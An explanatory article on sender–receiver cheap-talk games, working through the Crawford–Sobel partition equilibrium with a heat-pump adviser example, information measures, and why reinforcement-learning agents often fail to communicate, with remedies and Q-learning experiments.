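# How reinforcement-learning and language-model agents behave in sender–receiver games

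## Sender–receiver games and what theory predicts

A sender–receiver game models advice between two parties who may want different things. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, and the receiver has to make a decision that depends on it. The sender sends a message, the receiver acts, and the action determines what both of them get. Game theorists use these games to study when messages can carry information even though the sender might gain by misleading the receiver. More recently, researchers have put artificial agents in these roles. Some are reinforcement-learning programs, which adjust their behaviour to the rewards it brings, and others are large language models, which read the rules in a prompt and answer in text. Judging how well these agents play requires knowing what fully rational players would do.

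Suppose a household is buying a heat pump. The seller's adviser has surveyed the house and knows what size of pump suits it, but the buyer doesn't. The state, ω, is the right size. The message is what the adviser tells the buyer, and the action, a, is the size the buyer orders. Each party's payoff is a number that depends on the state and the action. The buyer wants the pump that fits. The adviser earns commission and would like the buyer to order a somewhat larger one, but not one so large that the buyer complains and returns it. The bias, b, is how much larger the adviser's ideal size is than the buyer's.

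The format began with a game that has no bias. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, trace it to the philosopher David Lewis's example of the lanterns of Old North Church. The sexton hangs no lanterns, one or two in the belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the redcoats are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Both men want the same thing, so they only have to settle on a code. When one party's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver gains nothing by listening to any message. The heat-pump adviser, like most real advisers, falls between these two cases.

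Predictions for sender–receiver games depend on what ties the message to the truth. In cheap talk, messages have no direct effect on payoffs and are not binding, and the receiver cannot verify them. In verifiable disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a signaling rule, known to the receiver, before learning the state. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a broker advising an investor as a case where it would be unreasonable to assume commitment. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same is true of language models, because they usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that an outsider could verify.

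### The Crawford–Sobel game

The standard theory of cheap talk under partial conflict comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their model allows a wide class of payoffs. The special case that researchers have carried over to artificial agents is the uniform-quadratic one. Chance draws ω from the interval [0, 1], with every value equally likely. The sender sees ω and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not ω, and picks an action a. The payoffs are

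receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The receiver does best when the action a equals the state ω, and the sender does best when a = ω + b. Each loses the square of the distance between a and their ideal action. Both know these payoffs, the value of b and the distribution of ω. With squared losses, the receiver's best action after any message is the average of the states that could have produced it.

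An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each party, in which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Full revelation, where the receiver can work out the state exactly, is not an equilibrium when b is above zero. Suppose the sender always reported ω and the receiver always believed it. With b = 0.12, a sender who saw 0.40 would want the action 0.52 and could get it by reporting 0.52. Any sender with room to exaggerate would do the same, so the receiver would be wrong to keep believing the reports.

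That argument requires a continuous state. Wolitzky (2024) works through a game with only four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. At b = 3/16, a sender who sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the resulting action misses the sender's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. But if b is below 1/8, even the smallest lie overshoots the ideal by more than the truth undershoots it, so full revelation is an equilibrium. This matters here because learning agents generally play on a grid of discrete states.

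When the state is continuous, communication can survive only in a vague form. Each message leads the receiver to some action, and a sender who saw ω picks the message whose action is nearest to ω + b. For any two actions there is therefore one cut-off state, with senders below it preferring the lower action and senders above it the higher, so the states that lead to the same action form an interval. Neighbouring actions must also be at least 2b apart, so only finitely many fit. This is because the midpoint between two neighbouring actions with cut-off t is t + b, while the lower action is an average of states below t and so cannot exceed t.

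Game theorists call the result a partition equilibrium, in which the sender reveals only which interval contains the state. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium in their general model has this form. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds. In the uniform-quadratic case, a reader can work out the intervals by hand.

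Let the boundaries be 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. A receiver who learns only that the state lies in interval j takes its midpoint, aⱼ = (tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2. Now consider the sender whose state sits exactly on the boundary tⱼ. (The usual word for a sender who has seen a particular state is a "type", so this is the boundary type.) It must be indifferent between the actions on either side. If it strictly preferred one of them, so would types just across the line, and they would switch messages. Indifference puts its ideal action halfway between the two:

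tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2 = (tⱼ₋₁ + 2tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/4

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The sender has an incentive to overstate the state, so messages that indicate higher states must be less precise.

This rule also limits how many intervals there can be. If the first has length ℓ₁, the N lengths sum to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Hence

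ℓ₁ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N

and this is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Solving the quadratic, the largest possible N is the smallest integer that is at least −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b). A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals and a bias of 0.1 allows two. From 0.25 upward there is only one, which means that the sender conveys nothing.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes this bound as a hard limit that no architecture can exceed. The bound applies only to agents that have reached an equilibrium, and whether a given agent has reached one is an empirical question.

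### A bias of 0.12 worked through

With b = 0.12, the formula gives −0.5 + 2.10 = 1.60, which rounds up to 2, so there are at most two intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, and the second is longer by 4b = 0.48, which makes it 0.74. The adviser in effect says "small" when the state lies in [0, 0.26] and "large" when it lies in [0.26, 1], and the buyer orders the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63.

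A sender at the boundary, 0.26, wants the action 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63. This sender is therefore indifferent between the two, as the construction requires. A sender who sees 0.20 wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, and says "small". A sender who sees 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, and says "large".

"Small" covers only about a quarter of the range because the adviser wants larger orders than the buyer does. Suppose they began by splitting the range at 0.5, with orders of 0.25 and 0.75. An adviser whose state lies above 0.38 would then do better by saying "large", because its preferred order, ω + 0.12, is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. Once the buyer notices, it takes "small" to mean [0, 0.38] and "large" to mean [0.38, 1], and its best orders fall to 0.19 and 0.69. The adviser then switches at 0.32, and in the next rounds at 0.29 and 0.275. Each correction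 halves the remaining distance to 0.26, where neither side has a reason to change.

The receiver's expected loss within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, the variance of a uniform variable. Weighting each interval by its probability gives

0.26³/12 + 0.74³/12 = 0.0352

A receiver who learned nothing would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.0833, on average. Using two words reduces that average loss by more than half.

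The sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus b², or 0.0496. If the sender revealed everything and the receiver acted on it, the sender would lose only b² = 0.0144. Before the state is known, both parties would therefore prefer full revelation, but the sender cannot credibly promise it because each type has a reason to exaggerate after seeing the state. This is why the power to commit, as in Bayesian persuasion, can benefit the sender.

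### Babbling, and too many equilibria

Suppose the adviser says the same thing about every house. The buyer learns nothing from it and orders 0.5. If the buyer will order 0.5 whatever the adviser says, no other message would help the adviser. Neither can gain by changing, so this is also an equilibrium. It is called babbling, and in it messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

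That argument doesn't depend on b, so babbling is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, including games where the parties agree completely. Garrido-Merchán gives a minimal example. The world is in one of two equally likely states, the sender has two symbols, and both players earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Each player earns 1 if they use the symbols to communicate the state, and 0.5 on average if they ignore them. Both arrangements are equilibria. A training run that ends with messages that carry no information has therefore converged to an equilibrium of the game, though a poor one.

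The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria do not work for cheap talk. Theorists typically check whether the receiver's beliefs would be reasonable after a message that the sender never sends in equilibrium. But Blume and colleagues explain that every equilibrium outcome in cheap talk can also arise from an equilibrium in which the sender uses every message with some probability. A babbling sender, for example, can pick messages at random. The receiver then never sees an unexpected message, so the check cannot rule out the equilibrium.

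There is usually more than one equilibrium, one for each number of intervals from one (babbling) up to the maximum (the most informative). At b = 0.12 there are two, and at b = 0.01 there are seven. Swapping the meanings of the messages produces still more, since "small" could just as well mean large if both sides knew it. Two pairs of agents trained separately can therefore end up with codes that are equally good but mutually unintelligible. Equilibrium analysis is, in the words of Blume and colleagues, "silent about how players arrive at an equilibrium". It also doesn't predict which one they will reach, or whether they will reach one at all.

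Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals, partly because both parties expect to do best in it before the state is known. Wolitzky's lecture presents a later argument for the same choice, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel. They reject an equilibrium if the lowest type would do better by revealing itself, if it could prove its type. A sender biased upward seems believable when it admits to the lowest possible state. At b = 0.12, the lowest type wants the action 0.12. Babbling gives it 0.5, so it would much rather reveal itself and get 0, and babbling is rejected. The two-interval equilibrium gives it 0.13, almost exactly what it wants, so it would not gain from revealing itself. In the uniform-quadratic game, only the most informative equilibrium passes this test.

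One way to derive the test assumes a tiny chance that the sender reports the state truthfully and a tiny chance that the receiver takes the report at face value. It also assumes that higher states never lead to lower messages, and that higher messages never lead to lower actions. The argument is persuasive for people who share a language, but much less obviously relevant to two programs whose symbols start out meaning nothing.

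A sender who conveys more than the most informative equilibrium permits contradicts the theory, but one who conveys less may not, since they may be playing a less informative equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore use the most informative equilibrium as their benchmark. The familiar prediction that communication declines as bias grows holds if the players coordinate on the best available equilibrium at each level of bias, which the theory alone does not guarantee.

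Outside the textbook case, even finding the benchmark can be hard. Babichenko and colleagues studied cheap talk with any finite number of states and actions. They found that a babbling equilibrium is trivial to find, but deciding whether any equilibrium leaves the receiver better off than babbling is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in all cases. Finding the sender's best equilibrium is easy if the receiver has only two actions, or if the number of states is small and fixed.

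### Measuring how much a message tells

Experiments need a number for how informative the messages were, and two are in common use. The first is normalised mutual information, the share of uncertainty about the state that the message removes. Write H(ω) for the Shannon entropy of the state, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pin the state down. Write H(ω | m) for the entropy that remains, on average, after the message. Then

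normalised mutual information = [H(ω) − H(ω | m)] / H(ω)

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, compute this measure from the sender's strategy in a game with six states. It is 0 under babbling and 1 under full revelation. Computing it for a continuous state requires dividing the interval into bins first, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues use twenty.

The second measure is the share of variance that the message removes, calculated from payoffs. If the receiver responds optimally, its expected loss equals the variance of the state that remains after the message. Dividing this loss by the babbling loss of 1/12 and subtracting the result from one gives the share. The table gives both measures for the most informative equilibrium at each bias. The losses and mutual information come from Hasani Balyani and colleagues, and the share of variance follows from the interval lengths.

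| Bias b | Intervals | Receiver's loss | Share of variance removed | Normalised mutual information (20 bins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full revelation | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 96% | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 84% | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 68% | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 58% | 0.18 |
| any, babbling | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% | 0 |

At b = 0.12 the equilibrium message removes 58 per cent of the variance but only 18 per cent of the entropy. Telling twenty bins apart takes about 4.3 bits, and a choice between two words supplies at most one, so a two-word code can remove at most 23 per cent of the entropy. For a buyer who cares only about large errors, though, the first rough division is worth more than all the later refinements together.

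*On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) covers both measures with one definition of uncertainty, the extra loss a decision-maker suffers from not knowing the state. This extra loss is the variance if the loss is squared error, and Shannon entropy if it is the logarithmic loss used to score probability forecasts. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) likewise counts a measure of information as valid if it corresponds to the value of news in some decision problem. The two columns disagree because they correspond to different decision problems, and only the variance corresponds to the receiver's problem in this game.

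The measures can even rank two senders in opposite order. If the twenty bins are numbered, a sender who reveals only whether the bin is odd or even conveys one bit and scores 0.23, above the equilibrium's 0.18. Yet this message moves the receiver's best action only between 0.475 and 0.525 and removes less than one per cent of the variance. Condorelli and Furlan report that other measures behaved qualitatively like mutual information in their simulations. This is expected when senders divide the states into intervals, but it would not hold for every code.

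Mutual information also depends on the grid. With a hundred bins instead of twenty, the same two-interval equilibrium scores 0.12. The grid can also change the equilibria. On the six states that Condorelli and Furlan use (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), a bias of 0.12 supports three messages, one for {0}, one for {0.2, 0.4} and one for {0.6, 0.8, 1}. The resulting actions are 0, 0.3 and 0.8, and every type prefers the action that follows its own message. This equilibrium scores 0.56. An agent that scored 0.5 at b = 0.12 would therefore reveal more than the best equilibrium in one experiment and slightly less in the other, so a score can be interpreted only against the benchmark for its own game.

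Finally, the measures differ in whose behaviour they assess. Mutual information computed from the sender's strategy stays high even if the receiver ignores every message, but the receiver's realised payoff does not. Communication requires both what Garrido-Merchán's glossary calls "positive signalling", where the message depends on the state, and "positive listening", where the action depends on the message.

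### Agents that learn the game and agents that read about it

The artificial agents in these experiments come to the game in two quite different ways. Condorelli and Furlan's agents start with nothing but a table of guesses. The sender's table has a row for each of the six states and a column for each of six messages, and each entry estimates the payoff from sending that message in that state. The receiver has a similar table of messages against eleven possible actions. After each round an agent moves the relevant entry a fraction α of the way towards the reward it has just received:

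new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

In their baseline runs, α is 0.1. Each agent usually picks the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, doing so less often as training goes on. Training lasts up to ten million rounds. This is a simple form of Q-learning. Neither agent is given the value of b, the payoff formulas or the other's strategy, so each learns only from the rewards it receives in the game. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), which also places a Q-learning sender in a cheap-talk game, cites these minimal information requirements as one reason the method is so widely studied.

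The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested have the full rules, which the reinforcement learner never sees, but none of the learner's experience. The neutral prompt states the value of ω, both payoff formulas and b, and asks for one short message with no explanation. The model answers once for each state, receives no reward and cannot find out how a receiver reacts. Its strategy has to come from its earlier training and whatever reasoning it does while answering.

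So the same gap between behaviour and equilibrium needs different explanations for different agents. If a pair of learners falls short of equilibrium, the first explanations to consider are a problem in the learning process, such as too little exploration, and the fact that each agent is adapting to another that keeps changing. If a prompted model falls short, the first things to check are whether it understood the game and whether it was following habits it already had.

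Blume and colleagues argue that useful communication cannot begin unless messages have some prior meaning, either from outside the game or from earlier rounds of it. Q-learning agents start without any such meaning, and their messages convey nothing until they develop it. A language model can already use English, so a message such as "the state is 0.40" should be understood from the first round. The sender doesn't need to find a code and only has to choose whether to use English honestly.

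The prediction may also change if lying lowers the sender's payoff or if some receivers take messages literally. In work by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani that Blume and colleagues describe, either condition makes full revelation possible again when the state has no upper limit. Every sender overstates the state, and a sophisticated receiver subtracts the exaggeration. A language model whose training penalised false statements might behave as though lying lowered its payoff. If so, the Crawford–Sobel partition is still the prediction for the payoffs written in the prompt, but those may not be the only payoffs that affect the model's answer.

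## Why trained agents often stop communicating

Agents trained on cheap-talk games often settle on babbling even when an informative equilibrium would give both a higher payoff. This outcome, called babbling collapse, results from how the agents learn and can happen even when their interests are identical.

### Two learners that start at random

The heat-pump adviser and the buyer play the earlier game with two states, two symbols and a shared payoff of 1 or 0. Half of all houses need a large pump and half need a small one. The symbols are a red card and a blue card, which have no meaning yet.

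Two numbers describe how they play. Signalling, s, is how much more often the adviser shows red for a house that needs a large pump than for one that needs a small pump. Listening, l, is how much more often the buyer orders a large pump after red than after blue. Then

average reward = ½ + ½ × s × l

When s and l are both 1, the pump always fits. If either is 0, the pump fits half the time, and changing the other makes no difference.

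Many of the early experiments used REINFORCE, a training method that makes a choice more likely when more reward than usual follows it. On average, this moves each agent up the slope of its expected reward. The slope for the adviser's chance of showing red when the house needs a large pump is l/2, so the adviser's incentive to signal depends entirely on how much the buyer already listens. The slope for the buyer's chance of ordering large after red is s/2, so the buyer's incentive to listen depends on how much the adviser already signals. Garrido-Merchán explains that in cheap talk, the gradient reaches the speaker only through the listener's behaviour.

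If both agents start almost at random, the adviser might show red for 51 per cent of the large-pump houses and 49 per cent of the others. If the buyer happens to have a matching bias in responding to the signals, s and l are both 0.02 and the average reward is 0.5002. Each agent's slope is then 0.01, compared with 0.5 if the other agent were already using the code perfectly.

The agents also have to estimate that slope from rewards of 0 or 1. For a large-pump house, the red card succeeds 51 per cent of the time and the blue one 49 per cent. Telling those rates apart by two standard errors takes about 5,000 trials of each card, or about 20,000 rounds once the small-pump houses are included. The buyer's behaviour keeps changing during those rounds. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint exploration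 problem, because neither agent can discover the value of the channel alone.

Random play in this small game is an unstable equilibrium. When s and l have the same sign, each makes the other grow, slowly at first, and learners with exact gradients and unlimited time would almost always escape it. A receiver that adapts quickly helps a great deal. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, a tabular Q-learning sender escapes babbling because its receiver responds at once to any change in the messages.

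But the agents do get stuck if the game changes slightly. Suppose 70 per cent of houses need a large pump. While the cards are still nearly random, ordering large is right about 40 percentage points more often than ordering small, whichever card the buyer sees. The buyer therefore learns to order large every time, long before the information in the cards, which would add two points, has any effect. The buyer now ignores the cards, so the adviser has nothing to learn from.

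A little signalling will not restore communication either. The buyer does better by ordering small after blue only if blue is more than 7/3 times as common for small-pump houses as for large-pump ones. If the adviser shows blue for 60 per cent of small-pump houses and 40 per cent of large-pump ones, the ratio is only 1.5. The pair's average reward stays at 0.7, when a working code would earn 1. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) calls such outcomes "shadowed equilibria". The better joint strategy looks poor to each agent until its partner adopts the other half.

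### What a commission changes

In this version, the numbers of houses are equal again, and the adviser earns a commission, c, for every large pump ordered, on top of the 1 for a pump that fits. When a house needs a large pump, showing red earns the adviser l × (1 + c) more than showing blue. When a house needs a small pump, showing red earns the adviser l × (1 − c) less.

With c = 0.5 and l = 0.02, red gains 0.03 in the first kind of house and loses 0.01 in the second. The adviser still prefers an honest card in both, so the full code remains an equilibrium. The difference between the two houses is still 0.04, as it was without the commission, so a mild conflict of interest doesn't slow the code's initial growth in this game.

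With c = 1.5, showing red for small-pump houses gains the adviser 0.01 instead of losing, so the adviser wants a large order whatever the house needs. The adviser's use of red still grows faster for large-pump houses at first, so a code can appear for a while. But once the adviser shows red for nearly all of those houses, it keeps showing red more often for the others until the signal carries no information, and the buyer rightly stops responding to it. No informative equilibrium exists here for the learners to miss, so this loss of communication is not babbling collapse.

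An experimenter who sees only the unused channel cannot tell this case from the one before it.

### Does communication need cooperation?

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) shaped the early view with a bargaining game. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent had its own hidden value for each kind of item. They alternated for a random number of turns between four and ten, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If neither accepted in time, both got nothing.

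Cao and colleagues studied agents that negotiated a division through two channels. One carried proposals, which were binding because an accepted proposal fixed the division. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols that committed the agents to nothing. The researchers opened one channel, both or neither. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals, but the other side had to accept or refuse without seeing them.

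The agents were small recurrent neural networks, trained with REINFORCE over 500,000 batches of 128 games. Selfish agents, rewarded only for the items they got, bargained well when they could see each other's proposals, starting with greedy offers and then making concessions. With only the free symbols, they got 75 per cent of the best possible joint reward, no better than the 77 per cent they got without communication, and most of their messages were one symbol repeated.

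Prosocial agents, each rewarded for the sum of both payoffs, reached 99 per cent with the symbols and 95 per cent without. Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the second agent's hidden values from the messages. It was right 81 per cent of the time for prosocial agents and 25 per cent for selfish ones, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The classifier did little better than chance on the first agent's values, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

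Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, and cited Crawford and Sobel in support. Neither the theorem nor the data supports so broad a conclusion. The theorem rules out all communication only above a threshold, which is a bias of 0.25 in the uniform-quadratic game, and the experiment tested only fully selfish and fully prosocial pairs. A simpler explanation for the silence is that a selfish agent whose proposal is hidden loses nothing by claiming the whole pool, whatever its messages suggested. The trained agents did claim everything. Messages between such agents probably could not have been credible under any training method. Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated play, where a deceived partner can retaliate, would give different results.

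Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested cases between full agreement and full conflict. They put the sender's and the receiver's ideal actions on a circle, a fixed angle apart. At 0° the two agree completely, and at 180° any move towards one ideal is a move away from the other. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning communicated under partial conflict, but they passed less information as the angle grew, and almost none from about 120°.

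Researchers who returned to the negotiation game found that one agent gained an advantage and learned to hide its information. A modest change to the rule for ending the game restored communication between selfish agents, which care only about their own reward. The early conclusion that selfish agents do not learn to communicate was therefore wrong as a general claim. Communication requires enough common interest that both sides gain from it, and selfish agents can have that.

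Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, which matters once the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. A message can carry information about the state and change what the receiver does, yet leave the receiver no better off than if it had ignored the channel. To demonstrate communication under conflict, researchers have to show that the receiver gains too.

This result is hard to compare with equilibrium because, at any angle other than zero, the circular game has no partition equilibrium with two or more intervals. In the Crawford–Sobel game, the intervals lengthen steadily from one end of the state space to the other. On a circle the last interval borders the first, so the lengths cannot keep growing all the way round. The agents therefore probably hadn't settled on a fixed code of the Crawford–Sobel kind. A code that kept shifting while staying useful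 would fit the result better, although measuring how much information passes at the end of training can't distinguish the two.

### Messages that nobody needs

A channel can also go unused because the receiver already has the information. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found a case that looked like successful communication until they examined the listener. Two agents played matrix games, in which each player has a table of its payoffs for every pair of actions. Both agents could see both tables, whose entries changed at random every round. Before acting, they exchanged messages, with no payoff penalty for sending them. An agent could announce its intended action, but there was no hidden state to report.

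After training with REINFORCE, each agent's messages seemed to announce its next action. In games where each agent had two actions, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.20, well above the level for random messages. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training, but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The mutual information was still 0.20, although the messages agents sent could no longer influence each other's actions. In the original setting, changing the message had almost no effect on the listener's choice in 89 per cent of test games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of those with eight.

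The correlation arose because the same hidden layers fed both the output that chose the action and the output that chose the message. Those layers learned to sort the games by which action was best, so the messages followed the same sorting. When Lowe and colleagues gave the messages their own network, the figure fell to 0.03. The listeners also had little to gain from using the messages. A separate classifier could predict the opponent's action almost as well from the payoff tables alone as from the tables and the message together.

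In the heat-pump game's terms, s was high and l was close to zero, which is positive signalling without positive listening. A drop in reward after removing the channel is weaker evidence of listening than it seems, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, including a message slot that has suddenly gone blank. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) add in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a channel's extra capacity may help an agent learn even if it carries no communication. Changing the message and watching the listener's action is a more direct test.

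### Separating failed learning from redundant talk

A recent robotics experiment lets us tell some of these causes apart. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained pairs of simulated robots with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. In every task, one robot, the sender, sees a hidden variable with four possible values, the other has to act on it, and the two share a goal. The sender picks one of four symbols (two bits) at each step.

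Chauhan and Bera compared a sender that learns its code with an engineered sender. They wrote the engineered sender's code by hand, so its receiver only had to learn to follow it. The engineered sender proves that a good two-bit code exists, so if the learned sender does worse, the channel's narrowness can't be the reason. Hill and colleagues (2025) also found that engineered messages worked far better than learned ones, but as Chauhan and Bera point out, that study gave the learned sender one bit per step and the engineered one a whole vector of numbers.

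The three tasks differ in how closely the robots are physically connected. In the first, a drone sees where the goal is and a ground vehicle has to drive there. In the second, two arms move one bar, and one arm can't see the target or the bar. In the third, two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles, so each can feel where the other is going. The table gives the average success rate over 25 training runs.

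| Task | No channel | Learned code | Engineered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle, no contact | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Two arms, one bar | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Two humanoids, fixed handles | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The humanoids have nothing to gain from a channel, because the handles already give them the information a message would carry. The zero for the drone and vehicle exaggerates the value of communication, because a hand-written strategy with no channel succeeds 24 per cent of the time. For the two arms, a code exists that nearly solves the task, but the learned sender does not do significantly better than silence. The arms share a goal, so conflict can't explain this failure, which is babbling collapse or very close to it.

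Chauhan and Bera then started the learned sender with a partner from an engineered run that could already follow a code. Success rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Part of that gain may come from the trained motor skills the new runs inherited and from their having twice as much training in total. Still, the runs show that a learned sender can find and keep a good code when its partner already responds to messages. The pair can't reliably find one from scratch, as the slopes in the two-card game would suggest.

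Results of this kind depend on the learning method and the length of training. RIAL, an older method for discrete messages, reached 0.691 on the two-arm task, significantly better than silence but still far below the engineered sender. The learned senders used a single symbol until roughly two million steps, and one channel that seemed to have failed at 0.38 reached 0.98 by thirteen million. Chauhan and Bera stopped every run at fifteen million steps, so some of the failed pairs might have started communicating later. The same doubt applies to any older report of silence that didn't test longer training.

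### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to let the training signal pass through the channel. If messages are continuous vectors, the receiver's error can flow back into the sender's network and indicate how the message should have differed, so the sender doesn't have to guess this from rewards. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that this effectively turns the two agents into one large network. It is a reasonable way to train a team of robots, but it requires access to the internals of both agents. It also adjusts the sender to reduce the receiver's error, so it doesn't suit a sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's, such as an adviser working for a seller.

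Eccles and colleagues keep the agents separate and add two terms to each agent's objective. One rewards a sender whose messages vary with what it has seen, and the other rewards a receiver whose actions vary with the message. In the two-card game, these terms push s and l away from zero even when the slope of the real reward is zero. Eccles and colleagues report easier learning in a one-step game and better performance in a longer one. When Chauhan and Bera tried the terms on the drone task, success was slightly lower with them (0.931) than without (0.983). This is little evidence about the terms' value, since agents on that task learn to communicate anyway. Chauhan and Bera did not try the terms on the two-arm task, where they were needed.

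*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, adding a training term that makes messages represent the agents' underlying observations. It assumes that the agents train together, even if they later act apart. This approach has a drawback when the channel is narrow. Chauhan and Bera proved that the best message under a tight limit encodes what matters for the receiver's decision, which may be much less than the sender sees. In the small family of problems they used as a check, codes built to reconstruct the state lost 47 per cent of the value of communicating. The percentage is particular to those problems, but the reason for the loss is general. When a message can carry only a little information, irrelevant details leave less room for what the receiver needs to make the decision.

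Another option is to reward agents for influencing each other. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), each agent simulated other actions it could have taken, estimated how the other agents would have responded, and received extra reward when its actual choice changed their behaviour. Agents can do this without centralised training by learning models of one another. Coordination and communication improved in social dilemmas, where private and common interests conflict.

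Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener makes learners less likely to settle into babbling, but doesn't eliminate it. Garrido-Merchán points out that if a listener ignores every message, all messages have zero influence, so the speaker still has no reason to prefer one over another. The extra reward also encourages influence of any sort, including manipulation that leaves the listener worse off.

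In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, Bhatt and Buro (2021) have the sender calculate, for each available message, how probable the true state would look to someone who knew the sender's current habits. The sender then picks the message that makes the true state look most probable. If the adviser shows red for 51 per cent of large-pump houses and 49 per cent of small-pump houses, red makes "large" 51 per cent likely and blue makes it 49 per cent likely. The rule therefore always picks red for a large-pump house and blue for a small-pump house. Signalling rises from 0.02 to 1 in a single step, and the buyer's slope rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The rule also treats an unused message as perfectly informative, which leads the sender to try it.

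Bhatt and Buro tested this with Q-learning on signalling games with randomly drawn payoffs, 1,000 with three states and 1,000 with thirty-two. Agents using the rule reached the best policy in nearly all runs, while independent learners often settled on a worse one. The receiver needs no special training. But the rule depends on both agents receiving the same payoff, as they always did in these games. With a commission of 1.5 and a buyer who has learned the code, an adviser who follows the rule shows blue for every small-pump house and earns 1, although red would earn 1.5. An adviser free to learn from its own rewards would therefore drop the rule.

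Starting from a trained listener assumes instead that somebody already has a code to teach. Codes from separate training runs aren't interchangeable. On the drone task, Chauhan and Bera's agents succeeded 98 per cent of the time with their own partners but only 14 per cent with partners from other runs. Relabelling the symbols to match as closely as possible still left at least 77 per cent of that gap.

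When interests conflict, changing the payoffs or the rules is more promising than changing the learner. Garrido-Merchán notes that a suitable payoff penalty on messages can make the informative outcome the only equilibrium, provided the penalty is higher for senders who would lie. The new ending rule in the negotiation game worked similarly, by giving both selfish agents something to gain from talking.

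## What Q-learning agents learn in the Crawford–Sobel game

Most of the agents that stopped communicating in the experiments above were playing games with no partition equilibrium for comparison. Two groups of economists have since tested Q-learning agents in the Crawford–Sobel game itself, on a discrete grid of states. Both found a good deal of communication, but they disagree about how the learning ends. When Condorelli and Furlan let a sender and a receiver learn together, the pair usually settled into one of the two most informative equilibria. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen prove that a learning sender never settles if its receiver always responds optimally and the bias exceeds a small threshold.

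### One round of Q-learning

Write Q(ω, m) for the entry in the sender's table for message m in state ω. Take Condorelli and Furlan's six-state game with b = 0.12, and suppose the state is 0.4, so that the sender's ideal action is 0.52. The sender tries the third message, whose estimate stands at −0.05, and the receiver answers with the action 0.6. The sender's reward is −(0.6 − 0.52)² = −0.0064. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards that reward:

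−0.05 + 0.1 × (−0.0064 + 0.05) = −0.0456

No other entry in the sender's table changes. The receiver updates its table by the same rule, using its own reward of −(0.6 − 0.4)² = −0.04.

To turn estimates into choices, Condorelli and Furlan use softmax, which gives every message some probability and favours those with higher estimates:

probability of m in state ω = exp(Q(ω, m)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(ω, m′)/τ)

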